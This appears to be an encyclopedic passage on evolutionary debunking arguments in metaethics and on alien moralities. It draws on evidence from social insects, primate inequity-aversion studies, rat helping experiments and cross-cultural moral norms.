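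Singer could reply that the Transarcturians would drop the rule if they asked whom a trespass harmed. They probably would, because Koon gives them an ethics otherwise like ours, but the question appeals to a concern about harm that they already have. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that impartial concern for everyone's good must come from reason, because evolution would hardly have favoured people who put themselves at a disadvantage to help strangers. Guy Kahane, whom Vavova quotes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, had already argued that if evolution gave us the partial altruism we start from, the impartial altruism we reach by reasoning from it should be equally suspect.

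The historian of science Robert Richards challenges Ruse and Wilson's alien code in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*. He agrees with Darwin that the human moral capacity evolved, but considers its judgments objective and binding on everyone. He argues that we cannot coherently conceive of a moral system fundamentally different from ours, whether for ourselves or for an alien species. In a 1986 defence of evolutionary ethics, he said that acting for the good of the community is what people mean by acting morally. On that view, Darwin's bees have our morality and apply it to a different way of life. It also follows that even strict rules would not be moral ones if the creature following them cared nothing for others.

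Philippa Foot gave some support to this kind of view in 1958. She pointed out that we can't make sense of someone who says that clasping one's hands three times an hour is morally good, unless he adds some special background, such as the belief that it brings rain. But her point is about the word "moral". A hand-clasper could agree not to use the word and go on clasping his hands, convinced that it mattered more than anything else. Richards could deny that this was a rival morality, but he would still have to show that the hand-clasper had a reason to care about anyone's good.

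### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street thinks that such a creature might have no reason to care. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. If people had evolved as lions did, she says, men would tend to feel that circumstances demanded killing other men's offspring, and the mothers would tend not to hold it against them. She concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value, and that a realist has to explain how this influence is related to the moral truth.

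A moral realist may say that natural selection shaped our values without any relation to moral truth, but then it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values had ended up anywhere near that truth. Or the realist may say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street considers this poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who felt that they should look after their children did so, and left more descendants as a result, whether or not the feeling was true.

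Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. She discusses Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", an imaginary character who makes no mistakes of fact or logic but wants above all to make other people suffer. Korsgaard would say that he contradicts himself somewhere. Street denies this, because she thinks that no particular values follow merely from valuing something. On her view, Caligula's values give him every reason to torture people, though we still have every reason by our own standards to stop him.

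Street's view is close to Ruse and Wilson's, but it ties a creature's reasons to what that creature values rather than to its species. Species matters only because relatives tend to value similar things. An alien who loved her children as we love ours would share many of our reasons. The coherent Caligula shares hardly any of them even though he is human, but he understands them very well because he has to know what people dread in order to inflict it.

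### What the debunker may assume

Katia Vavova, one of Street's critics, distinguishes two readings of evolutionary debunking arguments. On the first, we should give up our moral beliefs because we have no independent reason to think they are true. But we have no independent reason to trust our senses either. We can test our eyes against our ears, but we can't test all our senses without relying on any of them. Requiring an independent reason would therefore undermine the science that the debunker uses in her argument. For this reason, Vavova prefers the second reading, on which evolution gives us a positive reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken.

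An evolutionary argument against our moral beliefs needs more than the premise that natural selection favours fitness and not truth. Selection shaped our beliefs about cliff edges in the same way, and those are mostly true. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, shows that the argument also needs the premise that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Most people would accept this. For example, having as many babies as possible may be good for someone's genes, but hardly anyone considers it a duty.

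Vavova then asks how we know that having babies isn't a duty. If the debunker lets us rely on some of our moral beliefs, we can use the ones we are surest of, such as that pain is bad, to check and correct the rest. If she lets us rely on none, then as far as we know morality could be about anything, including having babies, and we can't say that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Without that premise, the debunker has given us no reason to think that we are wrong.

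A debunker may answer that we can know a method is bad without knowing any of the right answers. Someone who tries to identify the nineteenth American president by drawing from a hat of 45 names has about a 2 per cent chance of being right, and she can work this out even if she knows nothing about presidents. Vavova replies that the person drawing does know something relevant, namely that nothing connects the slip she draws with who held the office. The debunker would have to show, rather than assume, that evolution and moral truth are unconnected in the same way.

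Several realists have proposed connections between natural selection and moral truth, known as third-factor explanations. Enoch suggests that survival is good. Natural selection favours creatures that value their survival, so it has led us towards a true belief, though not because the belief is true. Knut Skarsaune argues similarly from the badness of pain, and Erik Wielenberg from the assumption that creatures like us have rights. Critics object that this begs the question. Vavova compares such reasoning to telling an optometrist that you can't be colour-blind because a chair is blue and looks blue to you.

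A Transarcturian could defend his species' moral code with an explanation of the same form as Enoch's. He could say that it is good to keep out of the forbidden zones, that natural selection favoured those who valued keeping out, and that selection therefore led his species towards the truth. He could also use Vavova's dilemma and ask how the explorers know that staying out of the zones is not a duty. Vavova accepts that she has shown only that evolution gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs false, not that they are true, so her argument does not establish which species is right.

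Koon thinks it is obvious that the Transarcturians should give up their belief when they learn about the thorium, and that, if we are realists, we should draw the same lesson about our own moral beliefs. But human readers come to the story already convinced that there is nothing wrong with entering an empty forest. Suppose the explorers had instead found that the Transarcturians' horror of torturing children evolved because it helped their ancestors to cooperate. Few readers would want them to give up that belief, although the explanation is just as unflattering. Koon could say that this only shows how attached we are to the belief, but the forbidden zones are still a less neutral example than they seem.

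### Judging aliens by what they value

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends realism, suggests judging another species' moral beliefs by what the species approves of. If all we knew about some aliens was that they had evolved, we would have no reason to expect their moral beliefs to be right. But if we learned that they were kind and wanted other sentient beings to do well, we could be fairly confident that they were on the right track, whatever had caused their beliefs. If they enjoyed torturing others for no reason, we would conclude that they were not.

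This tests the aliens against our own moral judgments, and they could do the same to us with theirs. Chappell accepts this and denies that there is any neutral test. He quotes Derek Parfit, who compared Street's demand to that of a despot who orders someone to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. Nobody could do it, but this would not mean that the clock was wrong. Street has replied that there are countless coherent systems of values, and that a realist who is sure his is the true one is like someone who insists she has won the lottery before hearing the result. Chappell answers that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning because of how the draw works, but no draw decided whether pain is bad. He thinks it far more likely from the start that pain is bad than good.

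The coherent Caligula would assign the opposite odds. Chappell would call him mistaken and Street would say he is mistaken only by our standards, but neither doubts that we can understand him.

Disagreement with aliens might give us some evidence that we were wrong. Vavova describes disputes about abortion with three people. Anne agrees with you on every other moral and political question, Beth disagrees with you on many of them, and Clarisse, a psychopath, disagrees on all of them. Anne's opinion should worry you most, because you agree on enough else to judge that she is usually sensible, and Clarisse's should worry you least. By this reasoning, Ruse and Wilson's aliens, who differ from us about nearly everything, give us little reason to doubt our views. Aliens who shared most of our values but were horrified by, say, the way we treat fish would be much harder to dismiss.

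### Whether logic and mathematics would fall too

If an evolutionary origin counted against moral beliefs, it might also count against beliefs about evidence, logic and number. Street argues that it does count against realism about reasons for belief. We take the fact that all the tigers we have met ate meat as a reason to think the next one will, because ancestors who reasoned this way survived. Vavova replies that this version of the argument undermines itself. It gives us a reason to believe that we can't trust our beliefs about reasons for belief, so we couldn't trust that reason either.

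Logic has the same protection. Koon notes that his conclusion follows from his premises by repeated use of modus ponens. Someone who turned his argument against modus ponens would therefore have to use the rule to attack it, as Nagel's critic did. An argument that moral beliefs are unreliable, however, needs no moral premise, unless Vavova is right that it depends on a hidden one.

It is less clear whether debunking arguments also threaten arithmetic. Richard Joyce, another debunker, argued in 2006 that they don't, because we can't explain why it was useful to believe that one and one make two without assuming that it is true. An ancestor who saw one lion go behind a bush and another go behind a tree, and concluded that there was only one lion, was in danger because there really were two. Justin Clarke-Doane objected in 2012 that we can explain the danger without numbers, by saying that there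 was a lion behind the bush and a different lion behind the tree. Field used the same method to do physics without numbers. On this view, our ancestors would have done just as well if numbers did not exist, so a realist about numbers has much the same problem as a realist about morality.

Natural selection should push all species towards counting small groups correctly, because a species that miscounted lions would die out on any planet with predators. Darwin's bees, however, thrive while killing their brothers, which we consider murder. So even if evolution casts equal doubt on the existence of numbers and of moral truths, it gives us more reason to expect species to agree about arithmetic than about morality.

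Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, considers the idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. Someone who reads a working thermometer meets this condition, because the reading would have been lower if the room had been colder. Moral beliefs that depend on evolved feelings seem to fail it, since the feelings would have been the same whatever the moral truth was. But Bogardus points out that some philosophers think reason can grasp directly that an act is wrong, without relying on feeling. If so, moral beliefs might escape this problem however our feelings evolved, and other species that could reason might grasp the same truths. However, a bee who felt certain of her sacred duty might also say that she grasped it directly. Bogardus adds that such insight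 fits badly with the view that nature is all there is.

### Moralities that people could not comprehend

Rakić and Katić (2025), in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, consider moral codes that humans could never comprehend, whereas everyone discussed so far can describe the alien codes they have in mind. They argue that our senses and intellects are so limited that other beings might live all around us without our noticing, as a worm may feel the effects of what people do without perceiving people as they are. They sort such beings by whether they are more or less intelligent than us and morally better or worse. More intelligent but morally worse beings would be the most dangerous. Beings superior in both respects might help us, but they might also sacrifice us. Rakić and Katić say that if humans knew they were morally inferior, they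 would have a duty to let the superior beings survive, even if this required human extinction.

But to rank a moral code above or below ours, we would need a standard that applied to both and enough understanding of the other code to apply it. If a more intelligent species set out to destroy us for reasons we could not follow, we could not tell whether it was morally better or worse than us. Rakić and Katić do use a standard, Singer's expanding circle, to predict that superior beings would count humans among those whose rights matter, but people can understand that idea. In a note, they mention Nicholas Agar's question of whether the values of radically enhanced humans could be better than ours in a non-relative sense, but they don't answer it.

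The idea of a moral reason that someone can never understand is not absurd. A dog at the vet's doesn't know why its owner is letting a stranger hurt it, and no training will teach it about infections. The owner's reason is still a moral one, because she is acting for the dog's good. More intelligent beings might likewise do something painful to us for our benefit, and we might be unable to understand the theory that explained why it helped. But we would still understand what was moral about it, since we know what it is to hurt someone for her own good.

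It is much less clear what could make a code a morality if we understood none of it. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 2014 that certain moral claims are true because of the concepts they involve, and that someone who rejected them all would no longer be talking about morality. Vavova suggests that one such claim might be that pain is generally bad for creatures like us. A wholly incomprehensible code could never pass this test, because nobody could check whether it contained any such claims. Darwin's notion of conscience offers a looser test. An observer might see that the members of a species made great sacrifices to keep certain rules, punished those who broke them and seemed distressed after breaking them. She could then predict much of their behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, which would be designation without interpretation. The Transarcturians would pass this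 test when they walked round a forbidden zone, but so might people keeping a religious taboo or a strict code of etiquette. To tell a morality from these, she would have to find out what the rules were meant to protect, which would require her to begin understanding them.

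## Evidence from animals and human societies on where moral norms come from

Darwin imagined that people raised under the same conditions as hive bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. Worker bees also kill their nephews by eating the male eggs that other workers lay. Nobody knows whether bees feel anything when they do this, but biologists can predict fairly well in which species workers will eat each other's eggs.

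### When a bee gains by killing her nephews

The prediction rests on a rule that the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the expected fraction of the helper's genes that the relative shares through recent common descent. For human sisters it is 0.5, so helping a sister favours the gene only if the sister gains more than twice what the helper loses.

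Relatedness is different in bees because males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have no father. A male passes all his genes to each of his daughters, so two workers with the same father share the half of their genes that came from him. They also share, on average, half of the genes they got from the queen, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A worker shares a quarter of her genes with a brother, because all of his come from the queen. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and half of 0.75, or 0.375, to a full sister's son.

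If the queen has mated with several males, many workers are only half-sisters. With *n* mates who father equal numbers, the average relatedness between workers falls to 0.25 + 0.5/*n*:

| Queen's mates | Sisters | Sisters' sons | Brothers | Gain from replacing a sister's son with a brother |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

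If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker gains by removing another worker's egg when this makes room for one of the queen's. She would gain even more from a son of her own, so each worker benefits both from laying eggs and from stopping other workers from doing so.

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher reported a test of whether honeybee workers police each other's egg-laying. As Ratnieks explains in *Male Production*, they used forceps to put queens' eggs and workers' eggs into neighbouring cells of a comb, then placed the comb in another hive. After an hour, many of the workers' eggs had gone, while queens' eggs remained. All 15 colonies they studied discriminated against workers' eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs in hives with a queen, yet only about one adult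 male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Ratnieks also describes a comparison he and Tom Wenseleers made of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps. Workers policed each other in all seven of the species studied in which they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of 34 others. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 per cent of males where relatedness favoured policing, and 14 per cent where workers were more closely related to each other's sons.

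Relatedness doesn't fully explain policing, since workers in seven species police even though relatedness gives them no incentive to. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) suggests that policing also makes colonies more efficient. If the queen has one mate, a worker loses 0.125 in relatedness for each nephew she replaces with a brother. She would break even if removing six eggs let the colony raise one extra young queen, related to her by 0.75. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that even small effects on efficiency can overturn the prediction from relatedness.

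What benefits a worker's genes depends on how her species breeds. If bees had consciences of the kind Darwin described, a honeybee might feel obliged to eat her sisters' eggs, while a bumblebee, whose queen usually mates once, might feel obliged to leave them alone. An extraterrestrial who had never seen a bee could derive both tendencies from Hamilton's rule once it knew how bees reproduce and how much policing eggs reduces a worker's own reproduction. It would then know what caused the behaviour, but not necessarily a bee's reason for it. If a honeybee thought her sisters' eggs were unclean, Hamilton's rule might explain how she came to think so, but not what she meant by "unclean".

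### Unequal pay for monkeys and apes

People often refuse an unfair offer even when they would be better off accepting it. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported something similar in capuchin monkeys. They tested five females, who had learned to hand back a small stone in return for food. Each monkey could see a partner in the next compartment, and always got cucumber herself, which capuchins like less than grapes. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the share of exchanges that the monkeys completed:

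| What the monkey saw | Exchanges completed |
| --- | --- |
| Partner got cucumber for a stone | 95% |
| Partner got a grape for a stone | 60% |
| Partner got a grape for nothing | 20% |
| Nobody there, but a grape in the partner's place | 55% |

The last row casts doubt on the claim that the monkeys objected to unequal treatment. According to Fletcher (2008), the psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys refused cucumber about as often when no other monkey got the grape. Brosnan and de Waal replied that refusals became more frequent during a test when a partner was eating the grapes, and less frequent when the grapes just lay there.

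Later experiments gave mixed results. Some researchers found the effect in capuchins and others did not. One study of chimpanzees found it only in males, another only in females. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore obtained the original data from 23 studies and analysed them together. The data covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Converted from logarithms, their main results are these:

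| Comparison | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner got a better deal, compared with all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food was on show, compared with none on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner got a better deal, compared with better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For an animal that would otherwise refuse one offer in ten, a ratio of 1.67 means refusing about one in six. The animals apparently disliked getting cucumber when they could see grapes, and it made no detectable difference whether another animal got the grapes. But the last interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and Ritov and colleagues accept that a single species could be an exception.

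Bonobos may be averse to unequal rewards. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and added data from an earlier study, for a total of nine. The odds that a bonobo completed an exchange were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. In a second experiment, either a person or a machine gave out the food. Chimpanzees in an earlier version had refused more often when a person gave out the food, with or without a partner present, as if the person had let them down. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave a partner the better food, which disappointment with a person can't explain. But they showed no such reaction when a person gave a partner the better food, and the researchers could not say why. Only three bonobos took part in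 the machine condition, so the difference may reflect individual variation.

Even a clear result would show only that an animal objects to a bad deal for itself. A monkey that throws away her cucumber doesn't stop her partner from getting a grape. People who steal presumably also object to being robbed, so objecting to one's own treatment is weak evidence of a norm. Better evidence would be a monkey that refused a grape because her partner had only cucumber, or that protested when an experimenter cheated a third monkey.

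### Why rats free trapped rats

Helping others is perhaps a better sign of moral concern than protesting about one's own treatment. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in a narrow tube and its cagemate loose outside for an hour a day over twelve days. The loose rat could open the tube's door, and 23 of 30 learned to do so, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or one that held a toy rat.

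The free rat may have opened the door just for company. To test this, the researchers had the door release the trapped rat into a separate compartment, and the free rats still opened it. But *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* objects that these rats had already learned to open the door in the ordinary version, where doing so gave them company. When Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested rats without that experience, they took much longer to open the door if it did not bring the two rats together. The rats also kept trying a door that never opened.

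*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports two results that count against the idea that rats help each other because they want company. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug did not free their cagemates, although they still opened a tube to get chocolate. In another experiment, rats opened a door for a rat stuck in a pool of water but not when the pool was dry, though opening the door would have given them company either way.

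These results suggest that the trapped rat's distress matters to the free rat, but they don't show that the free rat cares about the other one. It may want to end its own discomfort, like a passenger who offers a crying baby a toy to get some sleep. Researchers could test this by giving the free rat an easy way into a quiet room. If it left the trapped rat behind, it was probably trying to relieve its own discomfort. The behaviour's resemblance to a rescue is weak evidence of concern, since *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* describes ants digging and biting at a trap in a strikingly similar way.

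### What human societies agree on

Some moral norms are very widespread among human societies. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgment was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to search accounts of another 196 societies for words connected with these values, and found most of the values in most societies.

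The 2019 study tested whether people approve of cooperation, not whether morality consists of it. A search of the same accounts for rules about food, sex or gods would also find many. The agreement between societies is also quite general. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, point out that nearly every society restricts harming people, but that some allow men to harm women, or anyone to harm outsiders. Ideas of a fair share differ too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 per cent on average, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58 per cent.

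If every society agreed that people should return favours, there could be three explanations. Humans might have inherited a tendency to think so. Each society might instead have found that people who return favours get more help. Levy and Levy call this kind of solution a "good trick", a term they take from Dennett. Covering one's head in hot countries is another example, and it doesn't require a gene for wearing hats. Or people might have recognised that returning favours is right. Any of these would produce the same agreement, and more than one could be true.

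Studying more human societies won't show whether moral norms come from human biology, from the problems of living together, or from moral facts, because all humans have much the same biology and face many of the same problems. Studying a species with a very different biology that faced the same problems would help to separate the first two explanations. It would do less to test moral realism, since a realist can say that returning favours is right partly because it solves a problem that all social creatures have.

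### Doubts that natural selection produced morality

Ruse and Wilson, like Street, assume that natural selection strongly influenced the content of human morality. Levy and Levy doubt this. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed a great deal within centuries or even decades, much faster than genes could. Street's examples, such as the duty to help relatives, do look like products of natural selection, but Levy and Levy suspect her of choosing examples that fit. It is hard to see how believing that racism is deplorable, or that one should not eat meat, would have given anyone more descendants. Believing that a man may kill his stepchildren might well have done so, yet that belief is not widespread.

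They also think that evolutionary models explain less than Street needs. Hamilton's rule predicts that parents and children will sometimes help each other and sometimes conflict, depending on the costs and benefits. The rule also explains only behaviour, and a bee can eat an egg without believing that she ought to.

Ruse and Wilson accepted the idea that incest taboos grew out of an inherited aversion. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, develops two objections to this idea, from Bernard Williams and Arthur Wolf. The first is that the aversion is to sex with childhood companions, while the taboo is on sex between siblings, even those who grew up apart. The second is that disliking something is different from condemning it in others, as people who can't stand liver don't usually try to stop their neighbours from eating it.

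Richard Joyce's version of the debunking argument relies on a different claim, that natural selection gave humans a capacity for moral judgment, whatever the content of those judgments. He cites research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, which found that American children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventions. But Levy and Levy cite other studies in which this distinction appeared much later or people drew it differently. Indians, for example, treated as moral many rules about food and clothing that Americans treated as conventions.

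These objections are strongest against the claim that natural selection produced particular moral beliefs. Street claims only that it produced basic tendencies to value some things over others, which culture and reflection can redirect. Rapid moral change is compatible with this weaker claim, though Levy and Levy are right that she gives little evidence for such tendencies. Cofnas proposes a middle position. He suggests that the majority in early human groups enforced a few rules, for example against indiscriminate violence within the group, and that over hundreds of thousands of years this enforcement favoured people who found such rules easy to learn. He admits that all explanations of this kind are speculative.

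If culture accounts for most of morality, moral codes are specific to particular societies more than to the human species. Ruse and Wilson would then be wrong to place the main moral boundary between species, and an extraterrestrial might learn a human society's code much as an immigrant does.

### Whether liberal values are spreading because they are true

The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the way human morality has changed is evidence for moral realism. Over the past few centuries, many societies with different traditions have moved towards liberal values, for instance by abolishing slavery and giving women the vote. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised that these values are objectively correct, much as scientists in different countries come to agree on a theory.

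Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truths. Many people support liberal values because they gain from them. As societies become richer, they get better at suppressing violence, and people who live in safety empathise more easily. Cofnas thinks evolution gave humans empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so beliefs based on empathy are open to debunking too.

Self-interest is a better explanation of why women campaigned for the vote than of why people in Britain campaigned against slavery in the Caribbean. Empathy can explain the campaign against slavery, but a realist could reply that empathy is how people find out that others' suffering matters. Cofnas would then have to show that suffering doesn't matter independently of human feelings, or at least that empathy couldn't reveal that it does. This returns to the dispute between Street and the realists. Huemer's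 comparison with scientists is also too generous, because societies did not reach liberal values independently. Some of the richest and most powerful countries adopted these values early, and other countries had reasons to copy or obey.

Another intelligent species would provide a better test. On Huemer's view, Darwin's bees ought to become more liberal as they reflected on their way of life. On Cofnas's view, they would do so only if individual freedom served their interests or if they felt empathy for their brothers. If many species without such interests or feelings still came to value individual freedom, Huemer's argument would be much stronger.

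### Norms that other social species might share

Helping can also evolve between individuals who are not related. Suppose two individuals can each give the other a benefit *B* at a cost *C* whenever they meet, and that after each meeting there is a probability *w* that they will meet again. One of them helps until the other fails to help, and then stops for good. A partner who always helps can expect a total of (*B* − *C*)/(1 − *w*). A partner who never helps gets *B* once and then nothing. Helping therefore pays if

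*wB* > *C*

This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. If *B* is 3, *C* is 1 and *w* is 0.9, the helper can expect 20 and the cheat 3. The calculation doesn't depend on genes, sex or having a body, so it applies to any individuals who recognise each other, remember what happened and have something to offer. Levy and Levy caution that such models usually cover only two parties and that larger groups are harder to analyse. The evidence for reciprocity in animals is better than the evidence for fairness. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that capuchins have consistently returned favours in repeated food-sharing experiments, while experiments on unequal rewards have given variable results.

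Reciprocity is therefore one of the norms most likely to recur. Keeping agreements is another, at least among creatures that can talk about the future, because a promise lets two parties trade even when one has to go first. Some way of dealing with cheats would probably recur too. Ratnieks reports that, among nine wasp species and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys more of the workers' eggs. Policing can evidently deter cheating among animals that have no concept of wrongdoing.

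Other human norms depend on how humans reproduce and what can hurt them. A species that released millions of eggs into the sea and left them would not need a duty to feed its children, and one that reproduced by splitting in two would have no incest taboo. If all members of a species were genetically identical, their relatedness, *r*, would be 1, and natural selection could favour any sacrifice that increased another member's reproduction by more than it reduced that of the member making it. Such creatures might not need promises as humans do.

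A species that practises reciprocity might still lack much of what people value in morality. Reciprocity alone gives nobody a reason to help those who can never return the favour, such as a dying stranger or a much weaker species. Extraterrestrials could keep every agreement they made with each other and still see no point in making one with us.
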